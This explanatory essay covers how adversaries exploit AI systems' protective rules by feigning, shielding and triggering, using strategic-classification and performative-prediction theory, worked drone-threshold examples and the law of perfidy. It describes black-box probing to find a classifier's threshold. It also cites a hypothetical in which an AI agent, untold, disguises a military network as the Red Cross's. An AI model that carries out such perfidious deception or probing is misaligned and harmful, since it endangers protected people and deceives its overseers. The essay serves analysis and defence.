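# How adversaries exploit an AI system's protective rules, and what reduces it

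## Protective rules and three ways to exploit them

A protective rule makes a system refrain from acting when it detects a protected person, object or situation. A self-driving car follows one when it brakes for a pedestrian, and a chatbot follows one when it declines to explain how to culture a pathogen. A missile would follow one if it broke off its attack after detecting a red cross painted on its target's roof. Engineers built such rules long before AI. For example, a light curtain stops a factory press when a worker's hand crosses the beam. Nobody in the factory wants the press to stop at the wrong moment, but AI systems increasingly work on battlefields and public streets, among people who do want them to stop at the wrong moment. Anyone who knows what makes a system hold back can try to trigger that response when the system should act.

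In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) proposed an early version for weapons, called minimally-just AI. A human still chooses the target. The weapon's software can only abort the strike, and does so when the sensors detect a protected symbol, a protected site or a sign of surrender that the planners did not expect. The alternative was a machine that would reason about everything the laws of war permit, including whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and they regarded that as a distant goal.

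### Rules that protect and rules that grant a benefit

Most of the theory about gaming a decision rule concerns rules that grant something. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues begin *Strategic Classification* (2015) with school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child will do at school, so a school might use it to choose among applicants, and parents who learn this can fill an attic with unread books. Milli, Miller and colleagues noted in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019) that even people who would repay a loan open extra lines of credit to raise their credit scores.

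A drone that uses a formula to decide whom to spare has the same problem as the bank, because someone who does not qualify can try to look like someone who does. But the bank owes an applicant nothing until it approves the loan, whereas a wounded soldier already has a right not to be attacked, whether or not the drone's software recognises it. The applicant also knows that he is applying, so he can collect documents, ask why the bank refused him and try again next year. The soldier may not know that a machine is looking at him, and he gets no second chance if it misjudges him. Finally, the bank may set its threshold wherever profit is highest, while an army may not lawfully decide that sparing ambulances has become too burdensome.

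The harm from being fooled also varies. A bank that lends to the wrong person can lose the money it lent, while a weapon that mistakenly spares an adversary leaves that person free to kill.

### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

An AI system usually applies a protective rule with a classifier, a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, here "protected" or "not protected". Most classifiers first compute a score, a number for how strongly the evidence points to one label, and then apply that label if the score reaches a set threshold. The system spares an object *x* whenever *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, where *s*(*x*) is the object's score and *t* is the threshold. The decision criteria are the threshold and the signals used to compute the score.

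In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) ran a standard object detector over video of a mobile military hospital. The detector drew a box around each tent and each red cross, and a simple rule classified a tent as protected if its box contained a cross. Surrender is harder to detect because it is a change rather than an object. The system would have to detect a person holding a gun, then the gun on the ground, and then the same person with raised hands at some distance from it.

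The threshold determines which mistakes the system makes. Suppose a drone's software scores a hundred ambulances and a hundred military trucks from 0 to 1 by how closely each resembles an ambulance, and spares those that score above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it spares 97 ambulances and 10 trucks. At 0.8, it spares only 2 trucks, but also only 85 ambulances. No threshold eliminates both kinds of mistake as long as the scores of ambulances and trucks overlap, and an adversary who wants his trucks spared will try to increase the overlap.

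### The two errors

A protective rule can therefore fail in two ways. It can wrongly spare an adversary who has no right to protection, or wrongly deny protection to a person or object that has a right to it. Almost any measure against one error affects the other, so a measure can't be judged only by how many impostors it stops.

Devitt and colleagues work out how errors combine in a "minimally-just" weapon, which attacks only if neither the human operator nor the machine sees anything protected. Suppose each overlooks a protected target one time in ten, independently of the other. Both will then overlook it one time in a hundred. If each also sees protection where there is none one time in twenty, together they will call off nearly one lawful attack in ten. Assuming independence is optimistic, because dust and darkness hamper both cameras and pilots. A larger problem is that such error rates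 come from tests in which nobody tried to deceive the machine. An error rate of one in twenty for ordinary trucks can't be used to predict how the software will treat a truck painted to fool it.

Still, the case for such a veto is strong, because wrongful denial is common without one. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. Commanders had knowingly accepted the harm in a minority of them, but in the great majority people had mistakenly missed signs that civilians were present or taken civilians for fighters. In 2015 American forces struck a hospital in Afghanistan even though its staff had reported its location and it was on the list of places not to attack.

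Wrongful denial also tends to fall on people who can do little about it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) represents each possible appearance of a person as a point, and draws an arrow from one point to another if the person can change the first appearance into the second. A student who can retake an exam or switch to easier courses has several outward arrows. A wounded, unconscious soldier has only one arrow, which leads back to the same point. If stricter criteria for surrender require a new gesture, the soldier can't make it, although an impostor can rehearse it.

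Others could adapt in principle but do not know what the machine must detect. The red emblem was designed for human eyes, and *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) argues that its visibility has not kept pace with the sensors of autonomous weapons. A medic's cross painted exactly as the law prescribes may not show up on an infrared camera, which registers heat rather than colour. *The risks of autonomous weapons* (2022) argues that such weapons would disproportionately harm people with disabilities, partly because of bias in the AI. A classifier that expects two raised arms could fail to recognise the surrender of a man who can raise only one.

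### Feigning, shielding and triggering

Feigning exploits a protective rule by imitating something protected. For example, an armed group could copy an ambulance's transponder code onto a truck full of rockets so that a drone lets the truck pass. In war, feigning can amount to perfidy, the crime of killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting trust in a legal protection.

A militia parks a rocket launcher in the courtyard of a clinic. A drone correctly recognises the clinic and holds its fire. This tactic is called shielding, and it means placing people who really are protected next to oneself or one's assets. The patients have become what the law calls human shields. Douillard (2021), in *Human shields in contemporary conflicts*, describes a dilemma in which going ahead with the strike may kill innocent people and calling it off shows the militia that the method works.

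Triggering means setting off a protective rule on purpose so that the system stops doing its job. For example, a company that wants to ruin a competitor's busiest day could send a man to stand in the main aisle of the competitor's warehouse. If the warehouse uses driverless forklifts that stop whenever a person comes within a few metres, nothing would leave the building until he went home.

Feigning and shielding differ in whether the signal is true, which determines how much better detection can help. A perfect classifier, one that never mistakes a rocket truck for an ambulance, would end feigning. It would not end shielding, because the drone was already right about the clinic. The militia may even benefit, since it could then rely on the drone to notice the patients. Any answer to shielding must address what the drone or its commander does after detecting protected people, which is first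 a moral and legal question and then a technical one.

Triggering differs in its aim. The man in the aisle wants to keep the forklifts idle, not to protect himself. A shop dummy in an orange vest might work just as well, so the signal can be true or false. Even a perfect classifier would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the forklifts would drive past the dummy but still stop for the man. But the warehouse's operators have options that the drone's commander lacks. They can send the forklifts down another aisle or have a guard ask the man to leave. The damage grows with the length of the stoppage, so a quick recovery may help more than a more accurate classifier.

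Computer security has long made a similar distinction. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates integrity violations, which force a system to produce the outputs an attacker wants, from availability breakdowns, which keep other people from using it. Feigning resembles an integrity violation, and triggering resembles an availability breakdown. Shielding does not fit naturally into the taxonomy, because the classifier works as its designers intended.

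### How an opponent learns the criteria

To exploit a rule, an adversary needs some idea of what triggers it. The simplest source is publication, which is sometimes required by regulators and sometimes chosen by designers. Rules can also leak, which Hardt and colleagues give as one reason why secrecy is not a robust defence. In war, an opponent may also recover a crashed drone and take it apart.

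Without either, he can probe the system by showing it one thing after another and watching what it does. NIST calls an attack "white-box" when the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and internal design, and "black-box" when he knows almost nothing about it but can submit inputs and observe the answers. It rates black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the access that ordinary users have. Anyone who can get into the warehouse has that access.

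The last source is specific to protective rules. Where the law defines who is protected, an adversary can read the law. *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty on the protection of victims of war published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists pretences that count as perfidy, including feigned surrender, feigned wounds, feigned civilian status and the misuse of United Nations emblems. An adversary can use the same list to learn which signals a law-abiding enemy must respect. The drafters could not have kept this information secret, because each side needs it to recognise whom the other side's signals protect. Under the treaty, medical ships should carry a distinctive emblem because protection works only if others can recognise it, and when one side notifies the other of medical flights, it must state the number of aircraft, their flight plans and their means of identification.

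An AI system might draw the same inference on its own. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese imagine a software agent tasked with reducing the number of successful cyberattacks on a military network. Past data might show that attackers tend to leave the Red Cross's systems alone, and many websites explain that the organization's status protects it. The agent could then easily arrive at disguising the network as the Red Cross's own, without being told to. The case is hypothetical, but all the information the agent would need is public.

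Secrecy can therefore still hide some things, but fewer than it first appears. An adversary who faces a lawful opponent knows that a genuine ambulance will be safe, but he may not know which sensor detects the emblem, what other evidence the software checks it against, or how high the threshold is.

### Why consistency invites exploitation

People who want protective rules want them to work every time. A medic has to know that the emblem will still be respected tomorrow, and a commander has to know what a weapon will do before sending it out. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the ICRC has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their operators "cannot adequately predict".

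An enemy can exploit the same regularity. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei argue that rule-following itself makes machines vulnerable, though they grant some force to the view that machines should be harder to deceive than soldiers because they feel neither fear nor pity. An opponent can map and probe a system that applies its rule reliably. They call this vulnerability a compliance paradox, because the more faithfully a military builds its machines to respect protected status, the more an adversary gains by faking it. Unless the law forbids such fakery, they argue, states have a motive to make their machines respect protected status less.

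The forklifts show how few trials it may take to find the limit of a consistent rule. Suppose they stop for anyone within a fixed distance, somewhere between zero and ten metres. The man first stands five metres from a forklift's path. If it stops, the limit is at least five metres; otherwise, it is less. Testing the midpoint each time halves the remaining range, so after ten trials he knows the limit to within about a centimetre. This works only because the limit stays the same. A human driver who was alert in the morning and impatient by evening would make the measurements unreliable, but would also be less safe to work beside.

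A battlefield classifier weighs many signals at once, so adversaries take longer to work out how it responds, and they may lose a vehicle when they test it. Using cheap unmanned vehicles makes that loss smaller. A disguise that works is also more useful against drones than against human sentries, who each have to be fooled separately. Drones of one type tend to run the same software, so a disguise that gets past one will probably get past the rest until someone changes the code.

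The ICRC, though, is concerned with whether operators can predict the weapon's behavior, and this doesn't require that the enemy be able to predict it equally well. Much of the argument over remedies is about whether designers can give operators and protected people the certainty they need without also giving it to the adversary.

There are five competing answers. Secrecy keeps the adversary from learning which criteria to imitate. Publication lets outsiders find and repair weaknesses, and Galliott and Scholz called for open code and data for this reason. Randomization sets the threshold or picks the check by chance, so an opponent cannot be sure which one he will meet. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) studies this approach in a general setting. Human judgment leaves the decision, or at least the doubtful cases, to a person who can read what Human Rights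 Watch (2025) calls the "subtle behavioral clues" that mark out a wounded or surrendering soldier. Verified status relies on proof instead of appearance, for example through the Authenticated Digital Emblem, a certificate-based digital sign from the ICRC that Kwik and Wiese recommend in their Lieber Institute article.

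## What theory predicts when people know the rule

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features, at a cost, to get the outcome they want. In the basic model, a designer anticipates how people will react to a rule, then chooses and publishes it, and the people subject to it decide whether to change their features to satisfy it. The model is useful here because it quantifies the losses that result when people know a rule and shows who bears them, although it was not designed for war and several of its assumptions fail there.

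### The designer moves first

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) uses email spam as its case. A provider trains a filter on old spam, and spammers then write new messages with the filter in mind, so the filter has to sort messages unlike its training data. The paper models this as a Stackelberg competition, a game in which a leader (the provider) commits to a move and a follower (the spammer) sees that move before making his own. Email providers do not publish full descriptions of their filters, so a spammer who sees the whole filter is a worst case.

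Hardt and colleagues built a more general version. Their players are Jury, who publishes a classifier *f*, and Contestant, who has features *x* and may change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). The classifier answers +1 for "accepted" and −1 for "rejected". Contestant's best response, the change that pays him most given what he knows of the rule, is

Δ(*x*) = argmax over *y* of [*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)]

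where "argmax" stands for the *y* that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible. Going from rejected to accepted is worth 2, the difference between −1 and +1. If Contestant already qualifies, he changes nothing. Otherwise he looks for the cheapest features that would get him accepted, and adopts them only if they cost less than 2.

Jury wants *f*(Δ(*x*)), the verdict on the altered features, to match the true status of the original ones. Painting a red cross on a truck, for example, changes its features but not its true status. Jury's best choice is the classifier that produces the most matches after Contestant has responded, which will usually differ from the one that would do best if Contestant changed nothing.

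How hard that classifier is to find depends on the cost function. Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method for "separable" costs, where a change costs the price of the new features minus a credit for the old ones, and never less than zero. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For general costs, they showed that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it unless a widely held belief about computation is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) showed that, under a similar assumption, no efficient method can in general find even a local optimum, which is roughly a classifier that small changes cannot improve.

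Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose from each change to a message. Deleting a link to malware, for example, defeats the message's purpose. They then tested what happened when these estimates were wrong and when spammers gamed the filter more or less than the theory predicted. Their classifier beat a standard one even with large modelling errors and only a little gaming. This is encouraging for designers who can only guess at an opponent's costs, though a wrong guess in spam filtering doesn't put lives at risk.

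### Forty medical vehicles and eighty hostile ones

The drone in the earlier example scores vehicles by their resemblance to an ambulance. This time, forty medical vehicles have scores spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.0, and eighty hostile vehicles have scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.6. If nobody reacts to the rule, a threshold of 0.6 separates the two groups perfectly.

Suppose the enemy now learns the threshold. Hostile crews can raise their vehicles' scores with paint or a copied transponder code, while medical crews can't raise theirs any further because they have already marked their vehicles as the law prescribes. The cost to a hostile crew rises in proportion to the increase in score and exceeds the benefit of being spared once the increase passes 0.15, so no hostile crew will raise its score by more than that.

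With the threshold at 0.6, every hostile vehicle that starts above 0.45 can reach it. The range from 0.45 to 0.6 is a quarter of the hostile range, so the drone wrongly spares 20 of the 80 hostile vehicles. It doesn't wrongly deny protection to any medical vehicles. Raising the threshold to 0.75 stops the disguises, because even a hostile vehicle that starts at 0.6 would have to rise by the full 0.15 and would gain nothing by it. But the medical vehicles between 0.6 and 0.75 now fall short. They make up 0.15/0.4, or three eighths, of the 40 medical vehicles, so the drone wrongly denies protection to 15.

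If the two errors are equally bad, the higher threshold is better because it results in 15 errors rather than 20. If one wrongful denial is as bad as *w* wrongful sparings, the comparison is between 15*w* and 20, so the lower threshold is better when *w* exceeds 20/15, or about 1.33. A threshold in between doesn't help, because each increase of 0.01 from 0.6 to 0.75 stops another 1.33 hostile vehicles and denies one more medical vehicle. The best threshold is therefore at one end of the range, unless *w* is exactly 20/15, when all the thresholds are equally good.

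The break-even weight depends on how densely hostile vehicles are packed just below 0.6 compared with medical vehicles just above it, not on how good the disguises are. If hostile vehicles could raise their scores by 0.3 instead of 0.15, a threshold of 0.6 would spare 40 of them, and a threshold of 0.9 would deny protection to 30 medical vehicles. Both options would be worse than before, but the ratio would still be 1.33 (40/30), so better disguises don't change which option is better.

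The model doesn't determine *w*. Someone who thinks only of the crews might set it at ten or a hundred, while someone who thinks of the attacks a spared rocket truck could make next might set it much lower. The laws of war limit an army's choice, but anyone who deploys a threshold has implicitly chosen a value for *w*. An engineer who minimizes the total number of errors has treated the loss of an ambulance as no worse than the escape of a truck.

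### Who pays for a stricter rule

Milli and colleagues objected that work on strategic classification had looked at the problem only from the institution's side. A bank that anticipates gaming sets a higher bar, and honest applicants then have to clear it too. To measure this they defined the social burden of a classifier, which is the average over all truly qualified people of the least each would have to spend to be accepted:

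*B*(*f*) = E[ min *c*(*x*, *x*′) over all *x*′ with *f*(*x*′) = 1 | *y* = 1 ]

Here E stands for the average, and *y* = 1 restricts it to the people who deserve a positive answer.

Milli and colleagues proved that, once people game the rule, any threshold more accurate than the one that would be best without gaming also imposes a higher social burden. This holds at least when the difficulty of a change depends on how much it improves a person's apparent chance of being qualified. The most accurate threshold, the one that Hardt and colleagues' Jury would choose, is the most burdensome of all those worth considering. Milli and colleagues also found that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate. They illustrated both effects with FICO credit score data.

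Suppose the medical crews could raise their scores with the same effort as the hostile ones. At a threshold of 0.6, none would need to. At 0.75, fifteen would have to raise their scores, on average by half the largest increase worth making, so their effort would use up half the value of being spared. Averaged over all 40 medical crews, the social burden is about 19 percent of that value. An economist might consider this tolerable for keeping out 20 impostors.

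But the crews can't climb no matter how much they spend. The minimum they would have to spend is therefore infinite, and so is the average, which makes the measure uninformative for exactly the people a protective rule is meant for. A stricter bank makes a borrower open an extra credit line he didn't need, whereas the fifteen crews lose their protection. The argument of Milli and colleagues is stronger here than in lending, but the harm has to be measured by counting denials.

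### Models that change their own data

In the game so far, each side moves only once. Engineers update real systems, using data that the previous version helped to produce. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of this loop. It covers strategic behaviour as a special case, and also cases in which nobody is trying to cheat. For example, a bank that charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate makes him more likely to default, and drivers who follow a forecast of the fastest route congest it.

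The central concept is the distribution map, *D*(θ), which gives the distribution of cases that arise once a model with parameters θ is in use. In the vehicle example, θ is the threshold. *D*(0.6) contains 20 hostile vehicles at exactly 0.6, disguised just well enough to pass, while *D*(0.75) contains no disguised vehicles.

A model can then be good in two senses. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss (a measure of how bad predictions are) when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the model's own use has produced, so engineers who retrain on those data get the same model back. Stability is much easier to check, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. An engineer needs only the data from the model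 in use, whereas proving a model optimal requires comparing it with every other model on the data that each would produce, and most of those models have never been used. In strategic classification, the optimal model is the one that Jury would choose.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias shifts slightly towards whatever the forecaster predicts. With a natural bias of 0.2 and a pull of 0.1, a forecaster who starts from zero and keeps retraining will predict 0.2, then 0.22, then 0.222, and settle at about 0.222. This prediction is stable, but the optimal one is 0.25. Exaggerating the bias makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which more than offsets the error from exaggerating. Retraining never reaches the optimal prediction because each round treats the coin's behaviour as fixed.

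The vehicle example separates the two more sharply. With equal weights, the optimal threshold is 0.75. Nobody uses a disguise at that threshold, so all the hostile vehicles in the data fall below 0.6 and all the medical ones fall above it. An engineer who retrains on these data will conclude that a threshold of 0.6 would make no mistakes and that the current one denies 15 medical vehicles for no reason. The current threshold looks pointless because it deters the disguises that would otherwise appear in the data.

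### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data change in response to the model. If two models differ by some amount, the data they bring about differ by at most ε times that amount. The difference between two sets of data is their earth mover's distance, which is the least work it would take to shovel one into the shape of the other if they were heaps of earth. The other two numbers describe the loss function. A large γ means the loss curves steeply around its minimum, so there is one clear best model. A large β means the slope of the loss can change abruptly when the model or the data change a little.

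The proof shows that retraining two different models once leaves them at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. If that factor is one half, ten rounds of retraining shrink the distance about a thousandfold, so every starting point leads to the same stable model. Under a further mild condition on the loss, that model is also close to the optimal one. If the factor is 1 or more, or the loss lacks either of the two properties, retraining may never settle.

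The simplest failure in their paper is a prediction that always makes itself wrong. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast probability of a jam is above one half, so it stays clear, and return when the probability is below one half, so it jams. Someone who retrains each day on the previous day's outcome will forecast 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and no forecast is stable.

The drone's engineers end up in a similar loop. Suppose they can set the threshold in steps of 0.01, they count both kinds of error equally, and after each deployment they learn which vehicles really were medical. They then choose the threshold that would have made the fewest errors on the scores just recorded, taking the highest if several tie. They start at 0.60, and twenty hostile vehicles turn up with scores of exactly 0.60. A threshold of 0.61 would have excluded all twenty and denied protection to only one medical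 vehicle, so the engineers raise it to 0.61. The hostile crews then raise their scores by 0.01, and the engineers raise the threshold again.

| Threshold in use | Disguised vehicles sitting at it | Medical vehicles denied if it rises by 0.01 | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.65 | 13.3 | 6 | 0.66 |
| 0.68 | 9.3 | 9 | 0.69 |
| 0.69 | 8 | 10 | 0.60 |

The threshold creeps up as long as another step looks cheaper than giving in. At 0.69 it no longer does. One more step would deny ten medical vehicles, while going back to 0.60 would deny none and let through only the eight disguised vehicles in the record. So the engineers go back, 20 hostile vehicles put on disguises, and the cycle starts again. (With infinitely small steps, the turning point is at about 0.686.)

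Each time they move the threshold, the engineers expect far fewer errors than they get. When they move it from 0.60 to 0.61, they expect one error and get almost twenty, because the disguised vehicles move too. Over a full cycle, the drone averages 18.5 errors per deployment, 14 of them wrongful sparings, which is worse than leaving the threshold at 0.75. Counting denials more heavily shortens the cycle. If a denial counts double, the threshold turns back at 0.66. The engineers would stay at 0.60 from the start only if a denial counted for more than 20 sparings.

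In this example the data respond only mildly to the threshold. Raising it by 0.01 changes the average vehicle's score by only about 0.003, a sensitivity of roughly one third. The guarantee fails because the loss is a count of errors, which jumps whenever the threshold passes a vehicle and stays flat in between. It therefore has neither of the properties that the theorem requires of a loss. The theorem's limit on sensitivity would also be broken if the enemy used standard equipment. If all the enemy's trucks were the same model and scored 0.50, the enemy would disguise all of them at a threshold of 0.64 and none at 0.66.

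### Results from 2026

Work in 2026 has shown that such jumps are common and has tried to accommodate them. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give the example of Wisconsin schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff graduate much more often than students just above it, because only they get the help. Farina and Perdomo argue that wherever people act on a threshold, the data can jump and a stable model may not exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* had already shown that even when the data react smoothly and a stable model certainly exists, finding it is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is clearly above 1. Nobody knows a fast method for problems this hard, such as finding the equilibrium of a general game.

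Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. The designer runs any learning method with "no regret", meaning that its average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and then picks at random among the models it has produced. They proved that this mixture is stable however the population reacts. Their second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), reduces the number of models a designer has to deploy. Demanding a tenfold smaller error multiplied the number of deployments under the older method, but under the new one it only adds a fixed number, which depends on how many parameters the model has. They also showed that if the old condition holds, the designer can average the models in the mixture to get a single stable one.

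These guarantees are for convex losses, which are roughly bowl-shaped, such as squared error. A count of wrongly spared and wrongly denied vehicles isn't convex, and in the vehicle example no mixture of thresholds is stable. Whatever mixture of thresholds from 0.60 upwards the engineers try, a fixed threshold of 0.60 would have spared the same disguised vehicles in the recorded data and denied no medical ones. If they use only 0.60, 0.61 would have done better. The engineers could get a stable mixture by training on squared error instead. They would have no reason to revise it, but it could still make many mistakes, because the theorem doesn't limit how many ambulances it would deny. The framework also assumes that the population reacts to whichever model the designer has drawn, whereas a randomized rule meant to keep an opponent guessing relies on his not knowing the draw.

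Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the 2015 and 2020 papers, is more optimistic about plain retraining. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that an outcome is caused partly by the model and partly by something the model can't affect. If clicks on a video are 90 percent the result of where the platform displayed it and 10 percent the result of its quality, each round of retraining keeps 90 percent of the old error and removes the rest, so the predictions end up tracking quality. This can work no matter how much the model's influence outweighs that of quality, provided that the engineers add a penalty that keeps the predictions small. The predictions then still rank the videos in the right order, but their absolute values are not preserved.

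Hardt's result requires the outcome to respond to the prediction in a steady, proportional way, and mimicry at a threshold doesn't meet this condition. Hardly any of the vehicles that score exactly at the drone's threshold are medical, while all of those just above it are, and this jump moves with every update. A ranking is also of limited use to a drone, which must eventually decide whether to spare a vehicle. Still, if the rule relied on something the enemy can't alter, disguised vehicles would not cluster at the threshold, and updates would not have to follow them.

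A designer who wants the optimal model, and not merely a stable one, has to learn by experiment how people react. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (Du, Xie and Dong, 2026) presents a method that doesn't assume any particular form of reaction. It deploys a model, then several slightly altered versions, and estimates from the differences how the population responds. A rule with ten adjustable parameters would need twelve deployments for each step of improvement. The method also requires the average loss to change smoothly, and even then it may stop at a point that is only locally good. An online shop can run twelve variants in an afternoon, but an army would have to test twelve versions of its rule for sparing ambulances on real ambulances, including some versions worse than its current rule.

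Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2026), in *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics*, modelled many designers as well as many subjects, all of whom copy whoever is doing well. They did not assume that people know the classifier exactly. In their model, banks choose between a moderate and a harsh threshold. Good applicants can apply as they are or spend money to look even better, and bad applicants can fake their data cheaply or spend more to improve for real. When faking fools the moderate banks, one outcome is robust whatever the pay-offs: all the banks are harsh, good applicants pay to get in, and bad applicants keep faking without success. A gentler outcome, with moderate banks and some successful fakers, can also last if good applicants are common enough. With the pay-offs that Couto and colleagues chose, good applicants would have to make up more than about 77 percent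 of all applicants.

With 100 banks, a classifier that nobody can fool nearly eliminates the harsh outcome. With only ten banks and equal numbers of good and bad applicants, the harsh outcome still occurred about 14 percent of the time, because a bad policy can take over a small group by chance. Having fewer banks doesn't always make the harsh outcome more common, though. In one set of simulations with fakeable classifiers, it was most common at around 30 banks. These percentages mean little for war, because armies don't compete for customers and ambulance crews have no costly upgrade to buy. But only a small number of armies and manufacturers will ever set the thresholds of protective rules. If they copy one another, an unnecessarily strict threshold could spread without anybody having shown that it works.

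### Assumptions that fail in war

In Hardt and colleagues' game, both players know the cost function, but in war neither may know it. A militia that has never tried to fool a particular drone does not know what a convincing disguise requires, or even how its trucks score now, and the drone's designer knows even less about the militia's budget. In some models, the people being classified cannot see the classifier, which also changes their behaviour. The designer's ignorance can lead him to set the threshold too low or too high. Suppose he believes that hostile vehicles can raise their scores by 0.15 and sets the threshold at 0.75. If they can really raise them by 0.20, about seven get through, and he still denies protection to 15 medical vehicles. If they can only raise them by 0.10, a threshold of 0.70 would have been enough, and he has denied protection to five medical vehicles unnecessarily.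 He is likely to notice only the first mistake, because seven disguised trucks do damage that he can trace to the rule.

The rule also changes the cost of gaming it. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies a firm that doesn't know how its present decisions will affect the future cost of gaming, and cites evidence that lax oversight can lower that cost. Disguises seem likely to get easier to make in a similar way. Attackers have to experiment and perhaps lose vehicles before they can imitate an ambulance convincingly, but by the fiftieth imitation they need only a stencil and a list of instructions.

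Researchers also usually assume that the people who react are rational, in the sense of doing what benefits them most, as Fybish and Susnjak (2025) note in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works on performative prediction. Milli and colleagues themselves doubted that real people play exact best responses. But an attacker who is willing to die may be perfectly rational and still escape the model's limits. Hardt and colleagues fix the value of acceptance at 2, so anyone who would lose more than that by changing stays put. The driver of a truck bomb has already accepted his own death, so the danger of being caught in a disguise adds little to what he stands to lose, and reaching the target may be worth more to him than all of it.

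For such a driver, the limit of 0.15 depends only on what paint and electronics can achieve, no longer on what he is willing to do. If they can achieve 0.4, the threshold that stops every impostor is 1.0, and at 1.0 the drone denies protection to practically all of the 40 medical vehicles. Punishment and the risk of discovery only reduce willingness, so they don't deter this driver, but a signal he is technically unable to copy would still stop him. The model treats deterrents and technical limits alike as "cost", which is harmless for school admissions but misleading here.

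The model also assumes that each agent weighs his own cost against his own benefit. But a commander who orders the disguise may not drive the truck, so he can sacrifice other people's lives and keep the benefit himself. He can also send only his best-disguised trucks, or send more once he learns that the disguise works. The example holds the number of hostile vehicles at 80. If the disguise's success brought in another 80 with the same spread of scores, a threshold of 0.6 would wrongly spare 40 hostile vehicles, and the break-even weight would double to 2.67.

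The theory of retraining is also hard to apply on a battlefield. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the standard version assumes a population with no memory, which reacts to each model as if it were the first. But an enemy who has watched the threshold rise to 0.69 and fall back to 0.60 can wait for it to fall again. Retraining also requires knowing which vehicles really were medical. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, though only for the loans it granted. The drone's engineers may never learn what was inside a truck it spared, and after a strike too little of the truck may remain for them to tell.

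The model fits feigning best of the three ways to exploit a protective rule. It fits triggering with some adjustment, since a man who blocks a forklift also weighs what he loses by setting off the rule against what he gains. It fits shielding badly because nobody's features change. Modeling shielding requires a different game, in which one side chooses how many protected people to put at risk and the other chooses how much harm to them it will accept.

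## Faked protection in war, and machines that fall for it

The laws of war permit many kinds of deception. An army may cover its trucks with branches so that they look like bushes, but it may not paint them to look like ambulances and then open fire from them. Both tricks are deceptive, but the law treats them differently because of how the enemy is likely to behave afterwards. A gunner fooled by the branches will look harder at bushes, while one fooled by a fake ambulance may start shooting at real ones.

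### What the law forbids

The main rules are Articles 37 to 39 of Additional Protocol I. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, an entry in an online legal guide from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), lists four elements of the offence. The deception must concern a protection that the laws of war grant. It must invite the enemy to believe that he is entitled to that protection or must grant it. The deceiver must intend to betray that belief. Someone on the other side must be killed, injured or, on a broader view, captured. The ICRC holds that customary law, which binds even states outside the treaty, also forbids capture by perfidy. The United States, which never joined the Protocol, does not accept this view.

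Damage to property alone doesn't count as perfidy. For example, saboteurs don't commit perfidy if they drive a false ambulance up to an unattended radar and destroy the radar without hurting anyone.

Article 37 allows ruses and lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. These mislead the enemy without abusing a legal protection. Human Rights Watch (2003) explained that fighters in civilian clothes do not commit perfidy if they carry their weapons openly and don't pretend to be civilians.

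Forged messages are harder to classify. Akkuş (2025), in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions*, suggests that a fake video of a commander ordering his troops into a trap could be perfidious. This seems to stretch the definition, because soldiers who obey a forged order are trusting their own chain of command, not a legal protection. A fake video of a unit surrendering is a better example, if that unit then attacks the troops who stopped firing.

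Article 38 is stricter about emblems. It forbids any improper use of the red cross and red crescent, and CCDCOE's *Misuse of established indicators* defines improper use as any use other than the intended one. The ban is absolute, so it applies even if no one was hurt or fooled. The saboteurs at the radar broke it if their ambulance carried a red cross. An army also breaks it by painting a red cross on an ammunition depot merely to keep bombers away.

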